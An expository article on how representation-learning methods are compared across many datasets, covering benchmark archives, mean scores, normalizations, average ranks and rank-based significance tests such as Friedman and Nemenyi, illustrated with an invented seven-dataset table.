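# Comparing learned representations across many datasets: averages, ranks, bold figures and missing results

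## How methods are compared across many datasets

A learned representation is a vector of numbers that a trained model produces for an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a recording from a heart monitor. A simpler model then uses the vector for some task, most often classification. To find out which ways of learning representations work best, researchers usually run several methods on the same datasets and publish a score table, with one row per dataset and one column per method. When a table has a hundred rows, most readers look only at the bold figures and the bottom row, which summarizes each column as a single number. Researchers disagree about how to calculate that number, and the choice can change which method appears best.

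### Testing one representation on one dataset

The model that produces the vectors is the encoder. After training the encoder, a researcher freezes it so that it no longer changes, then runs a labelled training set and test set through it. A simple classifier learns to predict the training set's labels from the vectors. The encoder's score is the classifier's performance on the test set, which played no part in the training.

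Franceschi, Dieuleveut and Jaggi (2019), in *Unsupervised Scalable Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series*, worked this way with time series, which are sequences of measurements over time. For each dataset, they trained an encoder on the training series without labels. They then fitted a support vector machine, a standard classifier that draws a boundary between classes, to the encoder's vectors and the training labels, and scored it on the test set. They used the same encoder settings for a whole collection of datasets and did not tune the encoder to any task. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TS2Vec*, used the same protocol for a rival method.

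For text and images, researchers typically use a single encoder, already trained on other data, for every dataset. In *MTEB*, Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) turn the training and test texts into vectors and fit a logistic regression, a classifier with straight boundaries, for at most 100 steps. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) also uses logistic regression for images, but allows 1,000 steps and first rescales every feature to the same mean and spread.

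Freezing the encoder was not always the norm. According to *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026), evaluations of text encoders long relied on fine-tuning, in which the encoder keeps learning from each dataset's labels. A good score after fine-tuning may owe as much to this extra training as to the original representation, whereas a frozen encoder's score depends on what it had already learned. Freezing also takes little compute, and the same paper evaluates a 250-million-parameter encoder on a standard set of language tasks in under five minutes on one graphics processor.

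The score depends on the classifier as well as the encoder. A linear classifier can use only information that straight boundaries can separate, so an encoder that holds the same information in a less separable form will score lower. Comparisons therefore need the same classifier for every method.

### The collections

Results on one dataset are weak evidence that one method is better than another, particularly if a method's inventor picked the dataset. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) recall in *The UCR Time Series Archive* that in the first decade of time-series data mining, the vast majority of papers tested on a single artificial dataset that their authors had made, so comparing rival approaches was essentially impossible. The UCR archive, named after the University of California, Riverside, was created in 2002 to address this. It grew from 16 datasets to 45, then to 85 in 2015 and 128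 in 2018. All are univariate, meaning each series tracks one quantity.

Every UCR dataset comes with a fixed split into training and test data. Critics have objected to this, but Dau and colleagues defend it because it makes results exactly reproducible. If a method with no random step gives a different score when someone else runs it, the split cannot explain the difference, so something is wrong.

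In *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018*, Bagnall, Dau and colleagues (2018) released the University of East Anglia's companion archive of 30 datasets, whose series track several quantities at once, such as the three axes of a motion sensor. They complained that researchers in this area were still using very few datasets and claiming improvements without statistical comparisons. In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) examined 54 papers from 2025 that proposed new methods and tested them on the archive, and found that they used about 19 of the 30 datasets on average. Middlehurst and colleagues have since expanded the collection to 133 datasets.

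The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) compares representations of text, which are usually called embeddings. Muennighoff and colleagues assembled 58 datasets covering eight kinds of task, because a model that is good at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing may still be poor at search. In their main English comparison, for example, ST5-XXL had the highest overall average, 59.5, but scored only 42.2 on retrieval, where another model reached 50.3. In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) enlarged the suite to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages and cut the English benchmark to 41 tasks so that it takes less computation to run.

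*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on tabular data, the kind stored in spreadsheets. It examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51. Unlike the UCR archive, it repeats each test on several splits of the data, 30 for datasets with fewer than 2,500 samples and nine for larger ones. By November 2026 its leaderboard compared 99 methods, as reproduced in *TabAbax* (2026). TabArena tests complete prediction systems, so it is not strictly a test of frozen representations, but its grid of results has the same shape and raises the same problems.

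### Seven datasets and some definitions

Grids of this size are hard to check by hand. The invented table below shows the accuracy, in percent, of three methods on seven datasets. Method C is a weakened version of method A.

| Dataset | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 90 | 91 | 88 |
| D2 | 80 | 81 | 78 |
| D3 | 70 | 71 | 68 |
| D4 | 85 | 86 | 83 |
| D5 | 60 | 50 | 58 |
| D6 | 75 | 73 | 74 |
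| D7 | 40 | 38 | 39 |

These figures will support different winners.

A *score* is the number in a cell. Here it is accuracy, the share of test cases that the classifier gets right, so higher is better. Some collections measure error instead, so lower is better.

A *rank* is a method's place on one dataset, with 1 for the best. On D1, B has rank 1, A has rank 2 and C has rank 3. Tied methods each get the average of the places they occupy. If A had also scored 91 on D1, A and B would have occupied places 1 and 2, so each would have rank 1.5 and C would still have rank 3. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text retrieval, uses this rule for ties, and so do the usual tests on ranks. A method's average rank is the mean of its ranks over all datasets.

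A *win/tie/loss count* gives the number of datasets on which one method scores higher than, the same as, or lower than another. For A against C, the count is 7/0/0. Some authors count a win only if the gap reaches a minimum margin, which can change the count a lot when many gaps are small.

To judge whether a count of 7/0/0 could be luck, statisticians start from a *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no real difference. Suppose A and C were equally likely to win on each dataset, independently of the other datasets and with no ties. The probability that one method would win all seven is then 2/128, or about 0.016 (1/128 for A and 1/128 for C). This is a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

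The *significance level* is a threshold that the researcher sets in advance. If the p-value is at or below it, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference significant. Dau and colleagues advise a level of 0.05 or smaller "to satisfy reviewers", and 0.05 is indeed a convention. A p-value above the threshold does not show that two methods are equal, because a test on seven datasets can easily miss a real difference.

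A *missing entry* is a cell with no result for any reason, such as a failed run or a test that nobody tried. The invented table has no missing entries, but published tables often have them or leave out rows to avoid them. Yue and colleagues ran their own method on all 128 UCR and all 30 UEA datasets, but their comparison with other methods covers 125 UCR and 29 UEA datasets.

In that comparison, mean accuracy and average rank also order two methods differently. On the 29 UEA datasets, TS-TCC has a higher mean accuracy than T-Loss, the method of Franceschi and colleagues (0.682 against 0.675), but T-Loss has the better average rank (3.12 against 3.53). Middlehurst and colleagues found something similar when they gathered published results for six classifiers on 25 UEA datasets. ConvTran had the best average rank, but HIVE-COTE 2.0, an older classifier, won on the most datasets. The difference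 between the two was not statistically significant.

### Three sources of uncertainty

On D6, A beats C by 75 to 74. Whether A would win again depends on whether we retrain the models, draw new test cases for D6, or use other datasets. Each of these tests a different source of random variation, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

Training involves chance because a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, can determine an encoder's initial state and the order of its training data. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran each of 186 experiments with 100 different seeds. The scores often failed to follow a bell curve, especially in forecasting, and forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers. Researchers usually do three to ten runs, which can miss such failures.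 Coakley and Gundersen also describe an older comparison of two systems for finding names in text, with published scores of 90.94 and 91.21. When other researchers reran both with many seeds, the system with the lower published score performed better.

With frozen representations, random seeds affect the results at two stages: training the encoder and fitting the classifier. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) trains four encoders for each setting and fits five classifiers to each encoder, making 20 runs. It averages the five scores for each encoder and bases its margin of error on the four averages. This is correct for claims about the encoder-training method, because runs that share an encoder are not independent trials of that method, and treating them as such would usually make the margin of error too small.

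A finite test set also adds noise to measured accuracy. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, model this noise with a binomial distribution. If a classifier is right with probability *p* on each of *n* independent test cases, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At an accuracy of 75%, as for A on D6, that is about 4.3 percentage points with 100 test cases and 0.4 points with 10,000. Two methods tested on the same cases tend to get some of the same ones wrong, so the difference between their accuracies is generally less noisy than it would be if their errors were independent. Even so, a one-point lead on 100 cases means a net difference of only one correct prediction.

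Many real test sets are small. In the expanded archive of Middlehurst and colleagues, 60 of the 133 datasets have at most 200 test cases, and the smallest has four. AtrialFibrillation, a set of heart recordings in the original UEA archive, has 15. The six published accuracies that Middlehurst and colleagues list for it range from 0.133 to 0.4, which means the worst method classified two cases correctly and the best six. Dau and colleagues report that a researcher's results for a deterministic method differed from theirs by as much as 6% on some datasets because one side had rounded the data to six decimal places and the other to eight. Often only a single test case was classified differently.

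Running more seeds does not measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test items. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that handle images and text, reports standard deviations below half a point over three seeds. It warns against using them to judge whether two models differ, because every run used the same test items. The small spread is expected, since the seeds affected only how a trained model produced its answers.

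Whether the choice of data or the randomness in training causes more variation in scores seems to depend on the case. Bouthillier and colleagues studied five tasks and found that redrawing the data caused the most variation. The variance from the encoder's initial state was generally less than half as large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested a language model on 1,000 items and found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error of the test. A "±" beside a score is therefore hard to interpret unless the authors say what they repeated.

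Neither kind of repetition addresses the choice of datasets. Dau and colleagues showed why that choice matters with a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every time series and compares the rest in the ordinary way. They reported accurate results on 20 UCR datasets, and the method beat the untruncated baseline on all 20. On all 85 datasets then in the archive, it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66. A win here required an error rate at least one percentage point lower, which excluded one of the original 20.

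The choice of datasets can change a ranking even when nobody cherry-picks them. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven algorithms for spotting unusual data, drawing on 690 datasets. They varied one part of the comparison at a time and measured how much the rankings changed. The choice of datasets and the algorithms' settings had the largest effects, while random seeds had a negligible one. Several of the algorithms involve little or no randomness, so the result for seeds may not carry over to deep encoders, but this gives less reason to doubt the result for datasets.

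### Where the views divide

People can accept every cell of a score table and still disagree about what it shows. Their disagreements come down to four questions.

A method's rank depends on which other methods are in the table, so adding method C can change the gap in average rank between A and B even if their scores stay the same. Some researchers accept this, while others think that whether A beats B should depend only on A and B.

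When a method fails on a dataset, one can drop that dataset for every method, rank the failed method last, or fill the gap with a stand-in value. This choice arises in TabArena because one of its models, TabPFNv2, accepts at most 10,000 training samples and another, TabICL, handles only classification. TabArena's live leaderboard fills the gaps with stand-in values.

According to Oh (2026), in *Position*, readers may expect a method described as state of the art to have a meaningfully better average, win on most tasks, and keep its lead when the benchmark changes slightly. Oh writes that researchers currently check only the average.

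Results from an archive are most likely to hold for the kinds of data that make up most of it. The archive of Middlehurst and colleagues has 133 datasets, more than four times as many as its predecessor, but over three quarters of them record movement or signals from the body. Leading on this archive is decent evidence that a method will also lead on new wristband recordings, but much weaker evidence that it will lead on audio, which supplies only six of the datasets.

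## Ranking methods by their mean score

A method's mean score is the sum of its scores divided by the number of datasets. In the invented table, A's seven scores add up to 500 and B's to 490, so A averages 71.4 and B 70.0. C averages 69.7. Ranking by the mean puts A first, although B beats A on four of the seven datasets.

Twenty years ago, machine learning papers rarely averaged scores over datasets. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, reviewed five years of papers from a leading conference and found that at most 10% of the relevant ones in any year did so. Demšar took this to mean that researchers considered such averages meaningless. They have since become common. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied seven widely used benchmarks that rank models by average score,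 including MTEB, GLUE for language understanding and VTAB for images.

### What the mean estimates

People test methods on many datasets to learn how they would perform on datasets that nobody has tested yet. Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013) use this aim to justify the mean in *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*. They treat the datasets in a table as random draws from a field of application, such as gene-expression measurements from tumours. The average difference between two methods in the table then estimates the expected difference on a new dataset from that field.

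If an analyst must choose one method now for the next dataset from the field, and every percentage point of accuracy is worth the same, the analyst should choose the method with the highest expected score. Going by the table, B is more likely to come out ahead on the next dataset, but counting wins ignores their size. B's wins are all by one point, whereas A's are by 2, 2 and 10.

Other methods have no effect on the comparison. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the scores of A and B on dataset *i*, and there are *N* datasets, then

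mean(A) − mean(B) = (1/*N*) Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)

and no third method appears in the formula. A leads B by 1.4 points with C in the table, without C, or with fifty more methods. Summaries that use only the order of the methods can lack this property, and Zhang and Hardt construct a case in which two models tie for first place until a further model joins and puts one of them ahead.

Treating the datasets as a sample also gives the lead a margin of error. A minus B is −1 on each of D1 to D4, then 10, 2 and 2. These differences have a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Dividing by √7 gives a standard error of 1.5, slightly more than the lead itself. Boulesteix and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of datasets *J* that a study needs in order to detect a true difference Δ, when the differences have standard deviation σ:

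*J* ≈ (*t*₁₋α + *t*₁₋β)² / (Δ/σ)²

The two *t* values come from standard tables and depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm (α) and a miss (β). If A's true lead were 1.4 points, a study would need about 50 datasets for an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. Boulesteix and colleagues consider the usual five to ten datasets far too few in their field.

They also ran a study on 50 gene-expression datasets, which shows why a mean difference can't be judged by its size alone. Restricting a simple classifier to 500 selected genes lowered its error rate by 3.8 points on average, and restricting it to ten lowered it by 3.6. The second improvement had a much higher p-value (0.009, compared with 0.00005) because it varied much more from dataset to dataset.

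All this assumes that the datasets are drawn at random. Boulesteix and colleagues themselves call this assumption questionable, since researchers may prefer datasets from a favourite database. In that case, the mean estimates performance on the mix of datasets in that database.

### A lead that rests on one dataset

In the invented table, A's lead in mean score comes entirely from D5, where A scores 60 and B scores 50. Without D5, both methods total 440 over the remaining six datasets, so both average 73.3.

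Demšar criticizes averaging because one excellent result can make up for poor ones elsewhere, and one total failure can outweigh fair results on most datasets. Demšar allows that some people may want this, but says that in general we probably prefer classifiers that behave well on as many problems as possible. Extreme results also widen the margin of error. If B had scored 20 on D5 instead of 50, A's mean lead would grow fourfold to 5.7 points, but its standard error would also rise to 5.7, so the lead would hardly be more convincing than before.

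Dropping the dataset on which B does very badly doesn't solve the problem either, because a user of B would want to know that it fails on one dataset in seven. Boulesteix and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes treat datasets that behave differently as a nuisance and exclude them, which can bias the comparison substantially.

We can't tell from the table whether B's ten-point deficit on D5 is due to chance or a real weakness, but details of D5, such as the size of its test set, might help. If the test set had only 15 cases, like AtrialFibrillation's, ten points would amount to one or two predictions. If it had 10,000, the deficit would reflect a real weakness that needs explaining.

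An average is also fairly easy to game, because a large gain on one dataset counts in full. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated, for each model on a leaderboard, how many of the benchmark's datasets its developer would have to train on to bring it to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 language tasks, the median over 4,507 models was 13 tasks when models were ranked by their mean score and 22 when they were ranked by how often they beat the others. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the medians were 16 and 44.5.

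### Whether the scores are comparable

Averaging scores treats a point on D1 as worth the same as a point on D5. Demšar quotes Webb's remark from 2000 that it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable, meaning measurable on a common scale. Demšar adds that if they are not, their averages are meaningless, but makes an exception for related problems, such as databases on one disease from several institutions.

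Boulesteix and colleagues also quote Webb's next sentence, which Demšar leaves out. It defends the average by saying that a low average error rate does indicate a tendency toward low error rates on individual datasets. Both of Webb's sentences seem right. A method that averages 85 is probably better on most datasets than one that averages 60, but a lead of 1.4 points can vanish if a point counts for more on some datasets than on others.

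The problem is worst for errors with no upper limit, such as the mean squared error (MSE) of a numerical prediction or its square root, RMSE. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, considers one dataset where the typical MSE is about 0.1 and another where it is about 100. Suppose a new method halves the first error, to 0.05, and makes the second 1% worse, at 101. The mean error rises from 50.05 to 50.53, because the halving lowers it by only 0.025. Changing the unit can have a similar effect. Predicting house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies RMSE by 1,000, which can be enough for that one dataset to determine the ranking.

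*Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark for image models, uses several such measures, including the overlap between predicted and true regions and image fidelity in decibels. It averages each measure over the datasets of a single task, then converts the results to ranks before combining measures and tasks. MTEB is less strict and averages classification accuracies together with clustering scores and correlations. Enevoldsen and colleagues report a score of −2.5 for one English model on a test of sentence similarity in Indian languages, whereas an accuracy cannot be negative.

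Accuracy always lies between 0% and 100%, but the accuracy of random guessing differs between datasets. With equally common classes, guessing gets 50% right on a two-class dataset and 10% on a ten-class one. If every method has a result on every dataset, this difference does not affect the order of the means, because subtracting the guessing accuracy from each score would lower every mean by the same amount.

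The room above chance does matter. It is 50 points with two classes and 90 with ten. A common correction divides each method's gain over chance by this room:

(score − chance) / (100 − chance)

If D5 has two classes, B does no better than chance on it, and the correction raises A's lead from 10 points to 20. If D5 has ten classes, the lead becomes 11 points. The correction makes zero mean chance accuracy on every dataset, but it also gives two-class datasets more weight.

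Zhang and Hardt tested how much rankings depend on the spread of scores by imagining that some of a dataset's labels are replaced with random ones. If a share α of the labels is kept, a score *s* becomes α*s* + (1 − α)*p*, where *p* is the score on the randomized part. The methods stay in the same order on that dataset, but the gaps between them are multiplied by α. In the invented table, suppose only a quarter of the labels on D5, D6 and D7 are kept. A's leads there fall from 10, 2 and 2 points to 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, a total of 3.5. B's one-point leads on the other four datasets total 4, so B now has the higher mean.

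Zhang and Hardt found a pattern of label noise that reversed the order of 13% of all model pairs on OpenLLM, a leaderboard of six language tasks, while leaving at least half of each task's labels intact. They searched for the most damaging pattern, so ordinary differences in the spread of scores should reverse fewer pairs. They add that even when scores are on similar scales, some may be easier to raise, and a mean then rewards progress on those tasks more.

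### How much each dataset should count

Weighting every dataset equally is also a choice, and one alternative is to weight every task type equally. Enevoldsen and colleagues report both averages. On their benchmark for Indian languages, GritLM-7B beats e5-mistral-7b-instruct by 60.2 to 60.0 when datasets are weighted equally, but loses by 58.0 to 58.4 when task types are.

Thirteen of the benchmark's 23 datasets are classification tasks, where GritLM-7B scores slightly higher than the other model (60.0 against 59.6). Four of the seven task types, including clustering, have only one dataset each. Each type has equal weight, so the single clustering dataset, where the other model leads by 32.7 to 28.0, counts as much as all 13 classification datasets together.

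Averaging by dataset favours the kinds of data that contributors found easiest to collect. Averaging by type depends on how the types are defined, and it can give one small dataset a lot of influence. A user who needs an embedding only for search can ignore both averages and read the retrieval column.

To avoid fixed categories, *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) estimates how similar benchmarks are from their written descriptions. Similar benchmarks share weight, so near-duplicates no longer count several times over. The weights depend on the quality of the descriptions, though, and two benchmarks with similar descriptions may measure different abilities.

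### Putting every dataset on the same scale

Most ways to fix the problems with the mean either change the scores on each dataset before averaging them or use a different kind of average. The table below applies several of these fixes to A and B, with C also included in the comparison.

| Summary over the seven datasets | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 71.4 | 70.0 | A |
| Normalized score (best = 1, median = 0) | 0.43 | 0.57 | B |
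| Average gap to the best error (lower is better) | 3.6% | 4.4% | A |
| Average z-score | 0.63 | 0.06 | A |
| Geometric mean | 69.3 | 67.3 | A |
| Median score | 75 | 73 | A |
| Mean without each method's highest and lowest score | 74.0 | 72.2 | A |

The normalized score is one of several summaries that Erickson and colleagues report for TabArena. On each dataset, it gives the best method 1 and the median method 0:

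(median error − error) / (median error − best error)

Scores below zero become zero, so a very bad result lowers a method's mean no more than a mediocre one. This limits the effect of a single failure, but it hides all differences among the weaker half of the methods. With only three methods, the second-best method is the median and gets zero. The normalized score is then just a count of wins, and B leads by four datasets to three.

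TabArena also reports what Erickson and colleagues call improvability, the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given method's:

100% × (error − best error) / error

On D1, A's error is 10% and the best is B's 9%, so A's improvability is 10%. The units cancel, so the measure is suitable for RMSE, but small errors become very influential. A's one-point deficit on D1 gives an improvability of 10%, while B's two-point deficit on D7, where the errors are 60% and 62%, gives only 3.2%.

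These two repairs can rank methods differently on real data. On TabArena, the tuned and ensembled version of LightGBM has a better normalized score than the same version of CatBoost, another method built from decision trees (0.452 against 0.433). But CatBoost has the better improvability (7.6% against 8.3%, where lower is better).

A third option is the z-score, a method's distance from the average score on a dataset, divided by the standard deviation of all the methods' scores there. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for tabular prediction, found that this summary agreed closely with average ranks, with an average correlation of about 0.97. The z-score keeps some information about the size of a lead but can lose much of it. A's ten-point lead over B on D5 becomes 2.3 standard deviations, while its two-point lead on D6 becomes 2.4, because B's very low score on D5 increases the standard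 deviation there.

Under all three repairs, unlike the plain mean, a method's score depends on the other methods in the table. Adding a fourth method that scores 30 and comes last on every dataset lowers the medians and gives A partial credit for its second places. The normalized scores become 0.71 for A and 0.57 for B, which reverses their order.

Adding a method with a new best score can have the same effect on improvability. If we add a specialist that scores 90 on D5 and comes last on every other dataset, A and B are both so far from the best on D5 that the difference between their gaps there shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. B then moves ahead, with an average gap of 12.9% against A's 14.3%. With z-scores, adding C is enough to change the order. When the table holds only A and B, the winner on each dataset gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so B leads with four wins, but adding C puts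 A ahead.

A scale with fixed ends avoids this. For accuracy, the ends can be chance and a perfect score. Errors can be divided by the error of the same named baseline in every table, but someone still has to choose that baseline, and datasets where it does unusually well will get more weight.

### Other kinds of average

The geometric mean multiplies *N* numbers together and takes the *N*th root. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) recommended it for computer benchmarks, where engineers often divide each running time by that of a reference machine. Suppose machine X takes 20 and 40 seconds on two programs, and machine Y takes 10 and 80. Dividing Y's times by X's gives 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. Dividing X's times by Y's gives 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 whichever machine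 is the reference.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that this answer is consistent but "consistently wrong". Users care about total time, and Y takes 90 seconds where X takes 60. Smith advises adding up the times before dividing by a reference machine's total. This objection is convincing for times but weaker for accuracies, because the sum of accuracies on unrelated datasets isn't a quantity users care about. The original argument is also weaker for accuracies, because they already share a scale from 0 to 100.

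For two methods, the geometric mean of the ratios is

(Π *aᵢ*/*bᵢ*)^(1/*N*) = exp[(1/*N*) Σ (ln *aᵢ* − ln *bᵢ*)]

A method's geometric mean doesn't depend on the other methods being compared. Demšar points out that it amounts to an ordinary average of logarithms, and doubts that taking logarithms helps much. The invented table supports this doubt. On the six datasets without D5, where the arithmetic means tie, A's geometric mean accuracy is 0.5% higher than B's. But if we use error rates, which carry the same information, A's geometric mean error is 2.5% higher, so B is ahead. Logarithms magnify differences between small numbers, and the datasets with low accuracies have high error rates, so the two means emphasize different datasets. A single score of zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero.

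The choice of average often changes a ranking little when methods are far apart. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests how language models handle long inputs, combines three category scores with a harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A low score in one category lowers this mean more than it lowers the arithmetic mean. For example, scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (*ATLAS* prints 50.6, apparently by mistake). Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of 26 models by more than three places.

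Medians and trimmed means ignore extreme values, so they can reduce the influence of a dataset such as D5, but the ranking can depend on whether they are applied to each method's scores or to the differences between methods. The median of A's seven scores is 75 and that of B's is 73, so A leads by two points. The median of the seven differences (A minus B) is −1, so B leads by one. With ordinary means, these two calculations always agree.

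Trimming has the same difficulty. If we drop each method's highest and lowest scores, we lose D1 and D7, the easiest and hardest datasets, but keep D5, and A's lead grows from 1.4 points to 1.8. Dropping the largest and smallest differences between A and B instead removes D5 and shrinks A's lead to 0.2. Trimming the differences better addresses the worry about D5, but it works on only one pair of methods at a time and doesn't give each method its own score. The median also doesn't make a leaderboard harder to game. Gordienko and colleagues calculated that, on BIG-Bench Hard, a developer would typically have to train on 12 of the 24 tasks to top a ranking by median, one fewer than for a ranking by mean.

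## Average ranks and the tests built on them

An average rank uses only the order in which the methods finish on each dataset, whereas normalized scores, medians and trimmed means keep some information about the size of the scores. In the invented table, A comes second on D1 to D4 and first on D5 to D7, so its ranks add up to 11 and average 1.57. B averages 1.86 and C 2.57. A is ahead, as it was on the mean score, but B would lead if C were removed.

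Demšar's 2006 paper did much to establish this way of comparing methods. It recommended a set of significance tests on ranks and introduced a diagram for showing their results. *From Uniform to Learned Knots* (2026) follows the same protocol to compare 14 ways of preparing numerical data for neural networks, and describes the diagrams as widely used.

### Demšar's case against t-tests and ANOVA

Demšar surveyed 174 papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning, published from 1999 to 2003, that compared at least two methods. Each year, between a quarter and a half of them used some statistical procedure to compare the methods overall. When they used a significance test, it was almost always the paired t-test. This test takes the difference between two methods' scores on each dataset and divides the average difference by its standard error. If the result is far enough from zero,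 the researcher calls the difference significant.

Demšar objects that the paired t-test compares mean scores, which makes sense only if points on different datasets are comparable. With fewer than about 30 datasets, the test also requires the differences to be normally distributed. Researchers usually have fewer than 30, and a sample that small rarely reveals a departure from normality, so the assumption is hard to check when it is needed.

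The third objection is that outliers inflate the standard error. In the invented table, A leads C by two points on five datasets and by one point on the other two, which gives a t value of 9.3, far above the critical value of 2.45. If C had scored 30 on D5 instead of 58, A's average lead would more than triple, to 5.7 points, but t would fall to 1.4 and the lead would no longer be significant.

Some papers in the survey ran a t-test on every pair of methods, which means 21 tests for seven methods. If the tests were independent and no method were really better than another, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 level, called the family-wise error rate, would be 66%. Demšar found that only a few papers a year corrected for it.

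The standard way to compare several methods at once is repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA). It splits the variation in a score table into a part due to the methods, a part due to the datasets and a remainder, then checks whether the methods' part is large compared with the remainder. ANOVA also assumes normal distributions, but Demšar considers that a minor problem. A more serious problem is that it assumes sphericity, meaning that the difference between any two methods varies about equally from dataset to dataset. The invented table violates this assumption badly. The variance of A's lead over B is 16.3, while the variance of its lead over C, a weakened version of A, is only 0.24. Published tables often mix variants of one method with unrelated rivals, so this violation is probably common.

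Ranks avoid most of these difficulties. They run from 1 to *k*, the number of methods, whatever unit the scores are in, and Demšar would apply them even to model sizes and computation times. They also don't require the scores to be normally distributed. If the methods are equivalent, every order of them is equally likely on each dataset, so the distribution of the average ranks can be worked out by counting the orders.

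Average ranks also limit the effect of outliers. With *k* methods and *N* datasets, one result can change a method's average rank by at most (*k* − 1)/*N*. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, compared five classifiers on 30 datasets. On one of these, a set of handwritten digits, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 9.8% and another classifier scored 98.6%. If the nearest-neighbour classifier had also scored 98.6%, its mean accuracy would have been about three points higher, but its average rank would have improved by at most 0.13.

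In a small table, one dataset can still decide the order. With three methods and seven datasets, one dataset can add at most 0.29 to the gap between two methods' average ranks, which is exactly A's lead over B. B comes last on D5 whether it scores 50 or 5, but without D5, A and B tie on both average rank, at 1.67, and mean score.

### The Friedman test

Before comparing pairs of methods, Demšar recommends testing the table as a whole. The Friedman test, which Milton Friedman published in 1937, has the null hypothesis that all the methods are equivalent. Every average rank should then be close to (*k* + 1)/2, which is 2 for three methods. If *Rⱼ* is the average rank of method *j*, the test statistic is

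χ²_F = [12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1))] × [Σ *Rⱼ*² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4]

The second bracket equals the sum of the squared distances between the average ranks and (*k* + 1)/2. In the invented table, these distances are 0.43, 0.14 and 0.57, and their squares add up to 0.53. The first bracket is 84/12, or 7, so the statistic is 3.71. The researcher compares this with a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. For two degrees of freedom the critical value at the 0.05 level is 5.99, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

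By Demšar's rule of thumb, the chi-squared distribution is a good approximation only with more than ten datasets and more than five methods. For a smaller table, one can find the exact p-value by counting the possible results. Three methods can finish in six orders, so seven datasets allow 6⁷, or 279,936, sets of results, all equally likely if the methods do not differ. About 19% of them give a statistic of 3.71 or more, and this is the exact p-value. The chi-squared approximation gives 16%, which leads to the same conclusion.

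Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that the chi-squared version is too conservative, meaning that it rejects the null hypothesis less often than its significance level allows. They proposed a corrected statistic:

F_F = (*N* − 1)χ²_F / (*N*(*k* − 1) − χ²_F)

The term *N*(*k* − 1) is the largest value χ²_F can take, reached when the methods rank in the same order on every dataset. As the rankings approach full agreement, the denominator shrinks towards zero and F_F grows without limit. In the invented table, F_F is 6 × 3.71 / (14 − 3.71), or 2.17. This is below the critical value of 3.89, which comes from an F distribution with *k* − 1 and (*k* − 1)(*N* − 1) degrees of freedom, here 2 and 12, so the corrected test doesn't reject the null hypothesis either.

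Friedman's test ignores the sizes of the scores, but it found slightly more significant differences than ANOVA when Friedman compared the two on 56 problems in 1940. Demšar reproduces the results. At the 0.05 level, the tests agreed on 50 problems. Friedman's test alone found a significant difference in four cases, and ANOVA alone in two.

### The critical difference and its diagram

A significant Friedman result shows only that some of the methods differ. To find out which ones, a researcher can follow it with the Nemenyi test, which calls two methods significantly different if their average ranks differ by at least the critical difference:

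CD = *q* √(*k*(*k* + 1)/(6*N*))

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two average ranks if all the methods are equivalent. In that case, a method's rank on one dataset is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to *k*, so its variance is (*k*² − 1)/12. Two methods cannot share a rank, so a good rank for one makes a good rank for the other slightly less likely. With this dependence included, the difference between their ranks has a variance of *k*(*k* + 1)/6, and averaging over *N* datasets divides that by *N*.

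The multiplier *q* increases with the number of pairs compared, because the largest of many gaps is more likely to be large by luck. At the 0.05 level, it is 1.96 for two methods, 2.343 for three and 3.164 for ten. The invented table has a standard error of √(12/42), or 0.53, and a critical difference of 1.25. The following table gives the critical difference for other sizes of comparison.

| Methods | 7 datasets | 30 datasets | 128 datasets |
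|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.11 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 5.12 | 2.47 | 1.20 |

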